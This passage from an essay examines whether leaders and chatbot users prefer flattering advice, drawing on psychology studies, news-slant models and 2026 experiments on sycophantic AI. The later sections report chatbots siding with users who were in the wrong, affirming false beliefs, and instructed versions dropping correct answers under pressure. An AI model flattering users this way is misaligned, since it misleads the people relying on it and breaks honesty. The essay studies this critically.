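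With those weights, a powerful minister who expected the fund to last fifty years and was told twenty would lower the estimate to about forty-four. A less powerful person would lower it to about forty-two. Power makes some difference, but both would stay much closer to their own estimate than to the adviser's.

The advice about the jars was always right, so anyone who ignored it was bound to do worse. In another experiment, See and colleagues used other students' real estimates as the advice, and these varied in quality. People who had written about having power again took less advice. Their final estimates of university fees were off by $10,015 on average, against $8,748 for the others, but the difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard. The researchers also surveyed 208 people about to start a business degree, most of them still in full-time jobs, and asked their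 coworkers how well they took advice. Those who reported having more power at work took somewhat less, according to their coworkers.

Expertise did not overcome this in *Power, Competitiveness, and Advice Taking* (Tost, Gino and Larrick, 2012). People who felt powerful discounted experts as heavily as novices, apparently because experts made them feel competitive. When the researchers encouraged them to feel cooperative towards the adviser, they discounted experts less than novices. This result needs more caution than the others because Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in 2025, after an investigation concluded that she had committed misconduct involving data in other papers, which she denies. The investigation did not cover this paper, but an independent replication would be welcome.

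Ignoring advice is sometimes sensible. Schultze, Gerlach and Rittich found across three studies that assertive, self-directed people took less advice than others and made more accurate first estimates. Many leaders' confidence may therefore be partly justified. None of the advice in these experiments was unwelcome, since people had no reason to prefer one answer over another when estimating how many coins were in a jar. The experiments show that power makes people trust themselves too much, which would lead them to discount good and bad news alike. A minister with that habit has no particular reason to cancel adviser B, and may keep it for years while ignoring its advice.

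### Dislike of the messenger

People seem to dislike those who bring them bad news. Leslie John, Hayley Blunden and Heidi Liu reported eleven experiments on this in *Shooting the Messenger* (2019). In the first, participants entered a random draw and someone told them the result. Those who lost liked that person less, although the messenger had obviously not caused the loss. They did not come to dislike bystanders in the same way, and the effect was distinct from people's usual dislike of hearing things they disagree with.

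The researchers think that people look for an explanation of bad luck and settle on the nearest person. Participants disliked the messenger more when the news was unexpected, and this dislike was associated with a suspicion that the messenger had bad motives. When they learned that the messenger meant well, they minded less. Adviser B might therefore benefit from making clear that it wants the pension plan to succeed. But disliking someone for a few minutes is much less serious than dismissing them, and most participants had no power to dismiss anyone.

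On 1 August 2025 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that employers had added only 73,000 jobs in July, and it lowered its figures for May and June by a combined 258,000. Within hours President Trump dismissed the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, saying that the figures were "rigged" to make him and his party look bad. He gave no evidence. William Beach, whom Trump had appointed to the same post in his first term, called the dismissal groundless and pointed out that the commissioner does not see the figures until the staff have prepared them. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, defended the dismissal, saying that such large revisions needed explaining and that the president wanted his own people at the bureau so that the figures would be more reliable.

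It was fair to ask about revisions of that size. But the bureau revises its figures because some employers respond late, and an agency that wanted to hide something would be unlikely to publish the corrections. Whatever the president's motive, the next commissioner knows that dismissal can follow a bad report on the same day, and that knowledge can change how officials report bad news.

In Britain in 2009, the Labour home secretary, Alan Johnson, had a more defensible reason for dismissing David Nutt, who chaired the council that advises the government on illegal drugs. Nutt had argued in a lecture, later published as a pamphlet, that alcohol and tobacco did more harm than cannabis, LSD or ecstasy. Johnson asked him to resign, saying that nobody could be both a government adviser and a campaigner against government policy. Several council members resigned in protest. Johnson had a point about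 campaigning, since ministers have to answer for drug policy and advisers do not. But much of the lecture ranked harms, which was the subject the council existed to advise on, and the government had recently tightened the law on cannabis against the council's advice.

In early 2007 Néstor Kirchner's government in Argentina removed Graciela Bevacqua, who ran the consumer price index at the national statistics institute. For years afterwards official inflation stayed around 10%, while private estimates were often more than twice as high. The government defended its figures and fined economists who published their own. In 2013 the International Monetary Fund censured the country over the quality of its data. Rival forecasters exposed the official figures, as optimists about AI advisers would expect, but the government kept using them.

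These cases show that leaders on both the left and the right sometimes remove people who bring unwelcome findings. We can't tell from them how often this happens, because most presidents have left the statisticians alone after a poor jobs report most of the time, and that doesn't make the news.

### Leaders who want to know

The best evidence that politicians want accurate information comes from Brazil. *How Research Affects Policy* (2021) describes two experiments that Jonas Hjort, Diana Moreira, Gautam Rao and Juan Francisco Santini ran involving 2,150 municipalities. In one, mayors and other local officials were willing to pay to learn the results of policy evaluations. They valued large studies more than small ones and changed their beliefs when they heard the findings. In the other, the researchers told a random group of mayors about evidence that reminder letters persuade people to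 pay their taxes. This made their municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to use such letters.

Those mayors behaved much as the hopeful writers on AI expect leaders to. They paid more for better evidence, which is hard to explain if they only wanted agreement. But a reminder letter is cheap and brings in money, and probably few mayors had promised voters not to send one. The mayors learned of something useful they could do, without having to hear that an existing plan was failing. The experiment supports the view that leaders will use honest advice when it helps them soon, but it doesn't show whether the same mayors would have paid to learn that their favourite project was a mistake.

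Favouring flatterers can also damage a leader's reputation. Rogers, Sezer and Klein, in *Too Naïve to Lead* (2023), ran thirteen studies with 4,612 participants and found that people who see a leader do favours for a flatterer tend to conclude that the leader is naive and less competent. They also become less committed to the leader and think the organisation less fair. The main exception was that leaders whom the observers did not yet know could come across as warmer. Similarly, in See and colleagues' survey, coworkers rated people who took advice as better leaders, though someone who likes a colleague may rate them highly on everything.

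Concern for reputation should discourage a minister from keeping flatterers, but only if other people can see who the advisers are. Staff notice when a flatterer gets promoted, but they may never learn which chatbot the minister consults or how it answers.

Some leaders have gone further and given up some control over the advice they receive. When George Osborne became Britain's chancellor in 2010, he transferred the job of writing the official economic forecasts from the Treasury to a new, independent Office for Budget Responsibility. Earlier chancellors could favour forecasts that made their budgets add up. In September 2022 a later chancellor, Kwasi Kwarteng, announced large tax cuts without a forecast from the office, which had offered to prepare one. The price of government debt fell sharply, and he lost his job three weeks later. Many observers blamed the missing forecast for part of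 the panic, though the bond market had other problems that month.

People who lend to governments lose money when a forecast is too optimistic, and they can see whether a budget comes with independent figures. So even a chancellor who would privately prefer good news has a reason to pay for candid forecasts. Company boards may have a similar effect. McDonald, Khanna and Westphal (2008), in *Getting them to think outside the circle*, found that corporate governance influences whether chief executives seek advice from people who see things differently, and that such advice ultimately improves the firm's performance.

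In an interview with Henretty (2012), *Mirror, mirror*, Ithai Stern, one of the researchers on the study of flattery, advised leaders not to rely only on people who depend on them. He cited the way American presidents consult their predecessors, and said his advice did not come from his research. An AI adviser meets his standard fairly well, since the minister cannot promote it or ruin its career. The company behind it does depend on the minister's subscription, but one customer among millions has little influence over it. Whether most customers want the same thing might matter more.

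### Appointed dissenters

A leader who finds it hard to tolerate real opponents can appoint someone to play one, usually called a devil's advocate. David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan (1986) compared groups that used a devil's advocate with groups that simply sought consensus. The devil's advocate groups made better recommendations, but members of the consensus groups were happier, accepted their decisions more readily and were keener to keep working together.

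Appointed dissent works less well than sincere dissent. Stefan Schulz-Hardt, Marc Jochims and Dieter Frey (2002) put 201 employees and managers into groups of three to decide a business case. People who agree tend to look for information that supports their choice, and including someone who really preferred another option did more to prevent this than appointing a devil's advocate. Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers (2001) found that groups with a sincere dissenter produced more and better solutions than groups with a person playing the part. Group members don't have to wonder whether a devil's advocate might be right, because they know the role was assigned.

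Even an appointed dissenter who sincerely disagrees can be ignored. After the surprise attack of 1973, Israel's military intelligence set up a small unit to challenge the prevailing assessment. According to later reports in the Israeli press, the unit's head warned in the weeks before 7 October 2023 that Hamas might be preparing for a confrontation, but the prevailing assessment did not change.

So appointing a dissenter is worth doing, mainly because it takes little effort and brings in arguments that a united group would miss. AI makes it easier still, since a minister can ask adviser A for the case against the pension bill and have it within a minute. But the minister will know that A is arguing against the bill only because it was asked to. Adviser B's warning is closer to sincere dissent, which ought to make it more useful, but the warning may also make the minister less keen to keep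 working with B.

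## What audiences' choice of news shows

Researchers seldom learn what an adviser told a leader in private, but they can read what a newspaper printed and look up how many people bought it. This makes news the best-studied market in which people choose between competing sources of information. Researchers can use it to test whether customers want agreement for its own sake and whether competition brings them closer to the truth.

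### Experiments with a slanted newsletter

Readers tend to pick outlets that share their politics, but this doesn't prove they value agreement over accuracy. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model of reputation, people who want only the truth also come to trust like-minded outlets more. To separate the two motives, a researcher has to change what people believe about an outlet's slant while keeping the underlying facts the same.

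*The Demand for News* (Chopra, Haaland and Roth, 2024) reports experiments with over 7,000 Americans who had voted for Joe Biden or Donald Trump. The experiments used the Boston Herald, which only 3% of participants had read in the past year. In the first experiment, participants learned that Congress's non-partisan budget office had studied a Democratic bill for a $15 minimum wage. The office expected the bill to lift 900,000 people out of poverty and reduce employment by 1.4 million jobs. The Herald had published one article that gave only the job losses and another that gave both figures. The researchers told each participant about one of these articles, chosen at random, and then offered a free weekly newsletter of the paper's top stories on economic policy.

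The second experiment did the same with a Republican health plan. In one case, the Herald had reported only that the plan would leave over 20 million more people without insurance. In the other, it had also reported that the plan would cut the deficit by more than $100 billion.

Participants knew both figures, so they could tell what the one-sided article had left out. Anyone who cared only about accuracy should have wanted the newsletter less, whichever figure the article omitted.

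| Voters | Slant they learned of | Change in perceived accuracy (standard deviations) | Sign-ups after balanced article | Change in sign-ups after slanted article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden | Right-wing | −0.90 | 18.1% | −8.6 points |
| Biden | Left-wing | −0.72 | 18.9% | −2.6 points (not significant) |
| Trump | Left-wing | −0.54 | 19.1% | −5.2 points |
| Trump | Right-wing | −0.17 | 16.2% | +0.5 points (not significant) |

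Slant against a voter's own side put many people off, while slant in its favour made little difference. So people do not seem to want accuracy alone. But if they had wanted only confirmation, a friendly slant would have made the newsletter more popular, and it did not clearly do so among either party's voters. (The estimate for Trump voters is loose enough to allow a rise or a fall of about four points.)

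Biden voters largely tolerated the left-wing omission even though they thought it made the newsletter much less accurate. Trump voters thought a right-wing omission made it only slightly less accurate, so some of their tolerance may reflect trust rather than a preference for news they agree with.

To compare the strength of the two motives, Chopra and colleagues estimated a model in which the appeal of the newsletter is

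*u* = constant + *αs* + *βb* + chance.

Here *s* is how accurate a person expects the newsletter to be and *b* is how far they expect it to lean their way, both in standard deviations. Across all voters, the estimated weight was 0.24 on accuracy (*α*) and 0.35 on slant (*β*). For Biden voters who learned of the left-wing slant, lower expected accuracy reduces the newsletter's appeal by 0.72 × 0.24 = 0.17, while the friendlier slant raises it by 0.31 × 0.35 = 0.11, a net drop of about 0.06. For those who learned of the right-wing slant, lower expected accuracy and the less friendly slant together reduce its appeal by 0.51.

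Accuracy therefore gets 41% of the weight, but the margin of error runs from about 20% to 63%, so the two motives may well be equally strong. Biden voters without a college degree cared almost entirely about confirmation, while those with a degree gave the two motives similar weight, although the researchers had not planned this comparison.

People might also choose a like-minded paper because it may select the facts they most need. The researchers asked a separate group why the Herald had reported as it did. Of those who had heard about an omission, 54% attributed it to political bias, and only 2% thought the paper was choosing what would be useful to its readers. People who signed up for the slanted newsletter rarely gave its slant as a reason, which illustrates why surveys about wanting unbiased advice prove little.

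Signing up for a free newsletter is a small commitment, and more than four in five people declined even the balanced one. But signing up does seem related to what people will pay for. In another test, people who signed up for a similar New York Times newsletter were willing to pay 26% more for a subscription to the paper than those who did not.

*Do People Value More Informative News?* (2019), an earlier paper by the same researchers, reported a stronger preference for agreement. The researchers told some participants that the New York Times had reported both main findings on the Republican health plan. This made them 3.5 percentage points less likely to accept a free article from the newspaper, mainly because of those who had expected it to leave out facts that contradicted their own party. In a second experiment, learning that CNN had made a false claim did not reduce demand for CNN. The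 2024 paper has since replaced the 2019 one, and in its experiments balanced reporting did not clearly put anyone off. The earlier result therefore deserves less weight, but it still suggests that candour can lose customers even when they recognise it.

Fact-checking increases demand for some news sources more than others. Chopra, Haaland and Roth (2022), in *Do people demand fact-checked news?*, offered Democrats a newsletter about an economic relief plan and told some of them that its content was fact-checked. When the stories came from a source on their own side, fact-checking made the newsletter seem more accurate but had little effect on overall demand. Demand rose among moderates and fell among strong partisans. When the stories came from a source on the other side, fact-checking raised demand among all Democrats.

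An independent watchdog that certified AI advisers might have a similar effect. Certification could persuade a doubtful minister to listen to adviser B. But a minister already devoted to the plan might be less keen on adviser A if the watchdog checked its answers.

### When people look at the other side

American politics may bring out an unusually strong wish for agreement. *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct* (Hart, Albarracín and colleagues, 2009) combined 91 studies on many topics, with nearly 8,000 participants in total. In a typical study, people gave an opinion or made a decision, then chose what to read from a list in which half the items supported it. On average they preferred supporting information by 0.36 standard deviations, which would correspond to about 66% picking the supporting article if offered one on each side. Albarracín told the University of Illinois News Bureau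 it was good news that people were willing to seek out the other side about one time in three.

The preference varied widely around the average. It was 0.51 on issues connected with people's values, such as abortion, and 0.24 on other issues. It was weaker among people who were confident in their view (0.23) than among those who were unsure (0.45), presumably because confident people find opposing arguments less threatening. It was also weaker, at 0.16, among people who had just received support for their view. Adviser B may therefore do better to begin with what is right about the pension plan.

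The preference reversed when the task gave people a reason to look at the other side. They preferred opposing information by 0.39 when it was more useful for the task, and by 0.16 when supporting information was of little use. But these estimates come from only 11 and 9 groups of participants, and the tasks included preparing to debate an opponent. A minister might read B's forecast carefully before a parliamentary debate without caring whether it was right.

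The preference for supporting material was about as strong on questions that affected participants personally as on other questions, and one of the two statistical methods suggested it was stronger. People showed no preference between supporting and opposing material when both came from obviously poor sources, but a preference of 0.41 for supporting material when both came from experts. An AI adviser with an excellent record might therefore put some customers off, because its bad news would be harder to dismiss. But most of these studies offered good material on both sides, so people may have wanted the best arguments for their own view.

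These results come from brief choices of what to read, usually made by students, and half the evidence dates from 1981 or earlier. More recent findings differ on who is most selective. Hart and colleagues found a stronger preference among people committed to their views, but *Conservative bias, selective political exposure and truly false consensus beliefs*, a study of the refugee debate in Germany, found no general tendency for people with stronger ideologies to be more selective.

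People's hopes may also influence which news they choose, separately from their beliefs. In *When freedom of choice leads to bias*, people who faced a suggested threat to their health chose reassuring information, perhaps even when it contradicted their own opinion, though the researchers call this conclusion tentative. A minister who secretly expected the fund to fail might still prefer the adviser who said it was safe.

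### Why a second newspaper may not help

If readers like to have their beliefs confirmed, a newspaper has a reason to slant its reports. *The Market for News* (Mullainathan and Shleifer, 2005) uses a mathematical model to show why a rival may not win readers by being more accurate.

In the model, two papers each choose how they will slant the news and then set their prices. Readers subscribe to whichever paper they expect to enjoy more. Finally, both papers receive the same data, *d*, and each publishes a report, *n*. A reader who believes *b* gets

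*U* = *u* − *c*(*n* − *d*)² − *f*(*n* − *b*)² − *P*.

The first term is the basic value of reading a paper. The second is the reader's dislike of slant, the third is their dislike of news that contradicts them, and *P* is the price. The report that pleases this reader most is

*n* = (*cd* + *fb*)/(*c* + *f*).

Suppose the data show that the pension fund will last twenty years, but readers believe it will last fifty. If they care equally about slant and confirmation, their ideal report gives a figure of thirty-five years. If they did not care about confirmation, *f* would be zero and their ideal report would give twenty.

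When all readers share the same belief, competition between two newspapers lowers the price, but each slants its reporting as much as a single newspaper would. One that slanted less would please readers less and lose them to its rival. Mullainathan and Shleifer expected this on subjects where a country's readers largely agree, such as the bad intentions of a foreign government.

Now suppose that readers disagree, with beliefs spread evenly from −1 to 1 and zero as the neutral position. If their disagreement is not too great, a newspaper without competitors slants towards zero to keep readers at both ends. Two competing newspapers slant towards −1.5 and 1.5, so each takes a more extreme position than any of its readers.

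This happens because similar papers have to compete hard on price, since a reader loses little by switching. If the two papers start at −1 and 1 and one moves outward by 0.1, it loses just under 2% of its readers but can charge the rest about 3% more. Moving outward remains profitable until the papers reach −1.5 and 1.5, where the loss of readers cancels the gain in price. A reader in the middle must then choose between two slanted papers, when a single paper would have served them better.

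However, the result depends on the papers being free to set their prices. If both had to charge the same amount, a paper that moved outward would lose readers and gain nothing, so both would move towards the middle. AI companies that charged similar flat fees, or nothing, would have less reason to take extreme positions than the newspapers in the model.

Someone who reads both papers is much better informed. Mullainathan and Shleifer assume that papers slant by leaving facts out, not by inventing them. A paper that supports the government might leave out the forecast that the fund will run out of money, while an opposition paper leaves out the fund's healthy surplus over the next ten years. Together they print all the facts, so a person who reads both can be better informed than if there were only one moderate paper, even though each of the two is more slanted. But this holds only when the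 papers slant in opposite directions. Where all readers want to believe the same thing, both papers omit the same facts, and a reader learns nothing more from the second.

### Readers, owners and rivals

Newspapers might be slanted because their owners want them to be, in which case readers' tastes would matter little. Gentzkow and Shapiro (2010), in *What Drives Media Slant?*, tested this on 429 American daily papers by comparing their language with that of politicians. In 2005, Republicans in Congress said "death tax" 365 times and "estate tax" 46 times, while Democrats used the phrases 35 and 195 times respectively. Using 1,000 such phrases, they estimated how closely each paper's news coverage resembled each party's speech.

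Within the same city, right-leaning papers sold relatively better in more Republican areas, and left-leaning papers in less Republican ones. The researchers used these differences to estimate which slant would earn each paper the most money, and found that the average paper was close to its most profitable slant. A paper that moved one standard deviation away from that slant would lose about 18% of its circulation, though this estimate is imprecise.

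The politics of local readers explained about 20% of the variation in slant, and the identity of the owner about 4%, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Counting phrases is a crude way to measure slant, and Gentzkow and Shapiro suggest that around 63% of the variation could be noise. If so, readers' politics would account for roughly half of the real differences between papers.

Papers may also shape their readers' politics. To check, the researchers predicted each area's politics from church attendance, which a newspaper is unlikely to affect. They found much the same relationship, so most of it probably comes from papers responding to their readers.

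This is good evidence that companies adapt to what their customers want to read, whatever the owners believe. It doesn't show that competition makes matters worse, since few of these newspapers had a rival in the same city. It also compares the newspapers only with one another, not with the truth, so all of them could have been leaving out the same things.

In *Competition and Ideological Diversity* (2014), Gentzkow, Shapiro and Michael Sinkinson studied American newspapers in the early twentieth century, when many towns had several. They found that households preferred like-minded news and that papers used their politics to set themselves apart. As Mullainathan and Shleifer's model predicts, competition gave towns a wider range of political views. But a wider range also makes reading two papers worthwhile, so this result doesn't show whether readers ended up better or worse informed. That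 depends on how many read more than one.

### What people read when nobody is asking

Most people's news reading is less partisan than the experiments might suggest. Andrew Guess (2021), in *(Almost) Everything in Moderation*, examined records of Americans' web browsing in 2015 and 2016 and found that most people in both parties had fairly moderate news diets. The slant of Democrats' and Republicans' diets overlapped by nearly 65% in 2015 and by roughly 50% in 2016, an election year. A small group of partisans produced much of the traffic to heavily slanted sites.

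Many people hardly follow the news. In *Evaluating the fake news problem at the scale of the information ecosystem* (2020), Jennifer Allen and colleagues estimated that news made up at most 14% of the time Americans spent on media each day, and most of that was television.

So a preference for agreement doesn't necessarily put people in an echo chamber. It may be too weak to outweigh habit, convenience or an interest in the football results on the same site. We should therefore doubt that most users would change AI systems just to hear more agreement. The evidence is less reassuring about ministers, who follow politics closely, belong to a party and so probably have more in common with the partisan minority.

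People can also choose a slanted source without fully believing it. The Biden voters who tolerated a left-wing omission still rated the newsletter as less accurate, and they could allow for that when reading it. But readers cannot easily allow for facts they have never heard. David Broockman and Joshua Kalla paid a random group of regular Fox News viewers to watch CNN for a month in 2020. The viewers learned about events that Fox had covered little, and some of their political views became more moderate. Many presumably already knew that Fox leaned to the right, but not what they were missing.

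### An adviser that knows what its reader believes

Voters gain almost nothing personally from accurate political news, since a single vote rarely decides anything, but Chopra and colleagues still found substantial demand for accuracy. Someone who asks an AI adviser about a tax return or a rash has more to lose from a wrong answer and may value accuracy more, although Hart and colleagues' results on personal stakes are a reason for caution. A minister who asks about the state of a pension fund in twenty years is closer to the voter's position, with less to lose personally from a wrong answer.

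News readers also disagree with one another, and the benefit of reading two papers depends on that disagreement. People who ask an adviser about their own plans mostly hope for the same answer, that the plan is good. In Mullainathan and Shleifer's terms, they resemble readers who all share one belief, for whom competition does not reduce slant.

The biggest difference is that a newspaper prints one edition for everyone, while an AI system can adapt each answer to the beliefs of the person asking, which often show in the question. A company with such a system doesn't need to choose between audiences, so it doesn't need to take a position more extreme than any of theirs. If the evidence is neutral, the two competing papers in the example above each shift the news by 0.75. An AI that gave every reader the report they liked best would shift it by 0.25 on average. This would be more accurate than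 two partisan papers but less accurate than a single moderate paper, which would not shift the news at all.

Tailored answers are also harder for other people to criticise. Anyone can buy the opposition's newspaper and point out what it left out, but only the minister's office sees what adviser A tells the minister. Unlike a newspaper reader, the minister can ask an AI adviser what it omitted, but this helps only if the minister suspects that something is missing and wants to know what it is.

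Checking one AI adviser against another works less well than comparing newspapers. Two newspapers have different slants because they are written for different readers, but two AI advisers may give a minister the same slant if both have adapted their answers to the minister. To get a different slant, the minister would need to see how the same systems answer the opposition.

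## Whether users prefer AI that flatters them

A company has a commercial reason to fit its AI's answers to each user's beliefs only if users like the result. Experiments published in 2026 seem to conflict on whether they do. In some, people preferred a chatbot that took their side to a neutral or critical one. In others, researchers made an ordinary chatbot more flattering, and people liked it no better or even slightly less.

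### Chatbots that take the user's side

Much of the evidence that people like flattery comes from conversations about their private lives. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. Readers had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51% of the time on average.

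Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people each discussed a real quarrel from their past with an AI in a live chat. The AI took some people's side and disapproved of what the others had done. On seven-point scales, people whose AI took their side rated its answers 0.46 points higher than the others did and were 0.61 points more willing to use it again. They also trusted its ability and integrity more. After the chat, they were about a point more certain that they had been right and half a point less willing to make amends.

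Users seem to have cared more about whether the AI agreed with them than about how it wrote. In an experiment with imagined disputes, Cheng and colleagues varied both whether the AI took the user's side and whether it wrote warmly or like a machine. Taking the user's side raised ratings for quality and willingness to return, but writing style made no clear difference to either.

The less agreeable AI in these experiments was openly critical, so the results don't show how people feel about an adviser that sets out the considerations on each side. Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral version, and they noted that people often took neutral answers as quiet approval. This is also a problem for honest advisers, because a minister who reads a balanced page about a pension bill may conclude that the adviser supports it.

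Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues included a neutral AI in their comparison in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. Their 500 participants each described a personal problem and discussed it briefly with three unlabelled chatbots. One affirmed the user's views, one presented several perspectives without taking sides, and one questioned the user's reasoning. 54.6% of participants most wanted to keep talking to the sycophantic chatbot, compared with the third expected by chance.

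People chose the sycophantic AI for reasons that had little to do with the quality of its advice. They were more likely than the others to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging AI were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice. The researchers gave all three chatbots the same instructions about tone, so a warmer manner is unlikely to fully explain the preference, although it is hard to affirm someone's views without sounding warm.

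In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the AI seemed more capable to users when it sided with them. Gentzkow and Shapiro's argument about reputation could explain the difference, since a neutral AI, unlike a critical one, doesn't contradict users.

The appeal of flattery did not wear off quickly. Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week study with 1,364 people and gave most of them one of the three chatbots to consult 12 times about personal matters. People with the sycophantic AI consistently found the conversations more helpful, felt better afterwards and were more inclined to act on the advice. They also felt more understood from the start, and this advantage over the neutral AI grew. The topics favoured the sycophantic AI, because the researchers had deliberately chosen situations in which the user was considering or had done something unwise. About 84% of those with a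 chatbot finished all 12 sessions, and dropout did not differ significantly between the three chatbots, but the researchers were paying people to stay, which an AI company would not do.

Real customers show a similar pattern, with one exception. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analyses more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. An AI classifier flagged those in which Claude might distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, for instance by confirming a false claim. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to the flagged conversations, and also to those with signs that they had come to believe something false. But when they had acted on distorted advice or adopted a distorted value judgement, their ratings were well below average, and they expressed regret in many of these conversations.

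We don't know how the same users would have rated franker answers. But users seem to rate distorted advice highly until they feel its consequences, and then mark it down. We would expect this pattern if distorted advice damages an adviser's reputation only after the harm has become obvious.

### Making an ordinary chatbot more flattering

People choosing an AI adviser today would normally start with a default model, so it matters whether more or less flattery than the default would win customers. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Wajiha Naveed and Brandon Fain tested both changes by comparing four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. They left the first at its default and told the second to put accuracy before agreement while remaining respectful, the third to be supportive and criticise only gently, and the fourth to agree with the user even at the expense of the facts.

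The instructions had large effects. In a test where each version was repeatedly pressed to accept a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version was still right 82% of the time at the end, compared with 60% for the default, 45% for the gently sycophantic version and 9% for the strongly sycophantic one.

Naveed and Fain then had 200 people discuss three policy questions with one of the four versions, including whether a four-day working week should become standard. On five-point scales, people rated the default version 4.41 for satisfaction and 4.26 for trust, and the accuracy-first version 3.76 and 3.73. They also found the accuracy-first version less respectful, despite its instructions. But neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the default on any of these measures.

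People may have disliked the accuracy-first version partly because it made them less sure of their opinions. Their confidence fell after 14% of discussions with it, compared with 4% of discussions with the default. Some loss of confidence may well be healthy on disputed policy questions, but it is unpleasant to get from a product.

Conlon and Schwardmann ran a much larger test of extra flattery. Their 1,510 American participants each made ten decisions from a set of thirty that social scientists often study, such as how to divide money between a savings account and a share fund, how much to give a stranger, and whether to support a policy that would raise both incomes and prices. Before each decision, participants said which way they were leaning. They then made some decisions alone, some after about three minutes with a chatbot that imitated ordinary ChatGPT, and some after talking to a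 version with an added instruction to help them feel confident in their leaning.

The added instruction raised the share of the chatbot's arguments that supported the user's leaning from 62% to 77%. On five-point scales, users rated the more sycophantic version 0.07 points lower for usefulness and 0.03 points lower for enjoyment. The researchers also asked users whether they would like the same chatbot for a later decision, and carried out some of these choices. About 65% said yes overall, and the share was 1.5 percentage points lower for the more sycophantic version than for the ordinary one.

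These differences are tiny, and the one in willingness to return could be due to chance. But the experiment included about 10,000 conversations, so its margins of error are small. For willingness to return, the plausible range runs from a fall of about three percentage points to roughly no change, so the experiment is very unlikely to have missed a preference for extra flattery. Users did notice other differences between chatbots. Half of the conversations used GPT-5.2 and half the older GPT-4o, and people were over five percentage points more likely to want to use the newer model again. In this experiment, a company would have gained more customers by improving its model than by making it more flattering.

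The chatbots on sale also seem to have settled near this level of slant. In Conlon and Schwardmann's scan of 102 other models, all gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, but none was as slanted as the version with the added instruction. About three-quarters were somewhat less slanted than the experiment's ordinary chatbot.

### A penalty below the default, but no reward above it

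Users may dislike an AI that is less agreeable than the default without wanting one that is more agreeable. If so, the experiments seem to conflict only because they compared different levels of agreeableness.

| Experiment | Topic | Less agreeable AI | More agreeable AI | Which one users preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | A real quarrel | Disapproved of the user | About as agreeable as leading products | More agreeable |
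| Ibrahim and colleagues | Personal problems | Neutral or challenging | Affirmed the user's views | More agreeable |
| Naveed and Fain | Policy questions | Put accuracy first | Default | More agreeable |
| Naveed and Fain | Policy questions | Default | Gently or strongly sycophantic | No clear difference |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Economic decisions | Imitated ordinary ChatGPT | Boosted the user's confidence | Less agreeable, by a little |

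Cheng and colleagues' live chat study fits this reading well. Their sycophantic AI endorsed users about as often as leading products do, so the study in effect compared an ordinary chatbot with a critical one. Ibrahim and colleagues' result also fits, but it offers little evidence about how users would rate a default model. Language models tend to validate users unprompted, so the researchers used a second AI step to remove validating language from the neutral chatbot's replies. Participants therefore never used a default model, which might have been more popular than the sycophantic one.

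Only Naveed and Fain tested versions both more and less agreeable than the default chatbot in the same experiment. With about fifty people using each version, they could easily have missed a quarter-point gain from extra flattery. The default's score of 4.41 out of 5 also left little room for improvement. Conlon and Schwardmann's estimates are much more precise, but their experiment had no version less agreeable than an ordinary chatbot.

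Differences in topic could explain the conflict instead. Flattery was most popular when people were discussing their own lives, and extra flattery was least popular when they were making economic decisions with little pride at stake. People might want as much flattery as possible when discussing a quarrel but very little when choosing a savings account. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants were more eager to consult the chatbot on complex questions and questions with a correct answer, and less eager to consult it on moral ones, which suggests that many mainly wanted information.

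Differences in topic cannot fully explain these results, because the accuracy-first AI also lost approval on policy questions. But none of these experiments compared a default model with a more flattering one on a personal problem, and users might well prefer the more flattering model there. Too much flattery can put off even ordinary customers. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025 after users complained that it was too flattering.

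The choice of outcome measure explains less of the disagreement between Cheng et al. and Conlon and Schwardmann. Both studies asked people how good the conversation had been and whether they would use the same AI again, and the results were opposite. But none of the participants was deciding whether to pay for a subscription, and people making that decision may think harder about which adviser is more useful.

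It therefore looks fairly well established that users penalize an AI for being much less agreeable than the default. For practical decisions, it is well established that they don't reward extra flattery, but for personal decisions this is uncertain. These experiments tested large changes, such as telling an AI to disapprove or removing all its validating language, so a company that made its default model raise one more objection per answer might not lose any users.

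Users may like the default partly because they are used to it, in which case they could get used to a franker one. Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week study gives little support for this idea. People with the neutral AI came to feel slightly more understood, but most other ratings stayed flat or fell a little in every group. Three weeks is a short time to change a habit, though, and people might adapt more easily if their colleagues all used a franker AI.

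For the two companies selling pension advice to the minister, this would mean that adviser A gains little by becoming more flattering than its rivals, although adviser B would still lose customers by being much franker than its rivals.

### Whether users see through flattery

A taste for flattery would do less harm if users discounted flattering advice when making decisions. Conlon and Schwardmann found some evidence that they do. Among participants who decided alone, the choices of people leaning in opposite directions were 1.03 standard deviations apart. The ordinary chatbot reduced this gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth, even though most of its arguments supported what each person was already inclined to do. It also made participants more accurate on questions that had a correct answer. Of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann asked to predict the result, 82% expected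 the gap to widen.

Their explanation is that users expect flattery from chatbots and correct for it. Flattery then misleads them when there is more of it than they expect. Suppose a minister has learned that an AI adviser usually adds ten years to its best estimate of how long the pension fund will last. When the adviser gives a figure of thirty years, the minister assumes twenty, and the flattery does no harm. If the company then changes the AI to add twenty years, the figure becomes forty, and the minister assumes thirty, which is ten too many.

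This would explain why the more sycophantic chatbot left people's choices about as far apart as they were with no chatbot. It would also explain why people who used AI at least once a week moved further from their initial leanings than other participants, since they had more experience of how chatbots flatter. But frequent users may just be better at getting useful information out of a chatbot. A minister also can't correct a forecast that the adviser doesn't give, and Adviser A left out the twenty-year figure.

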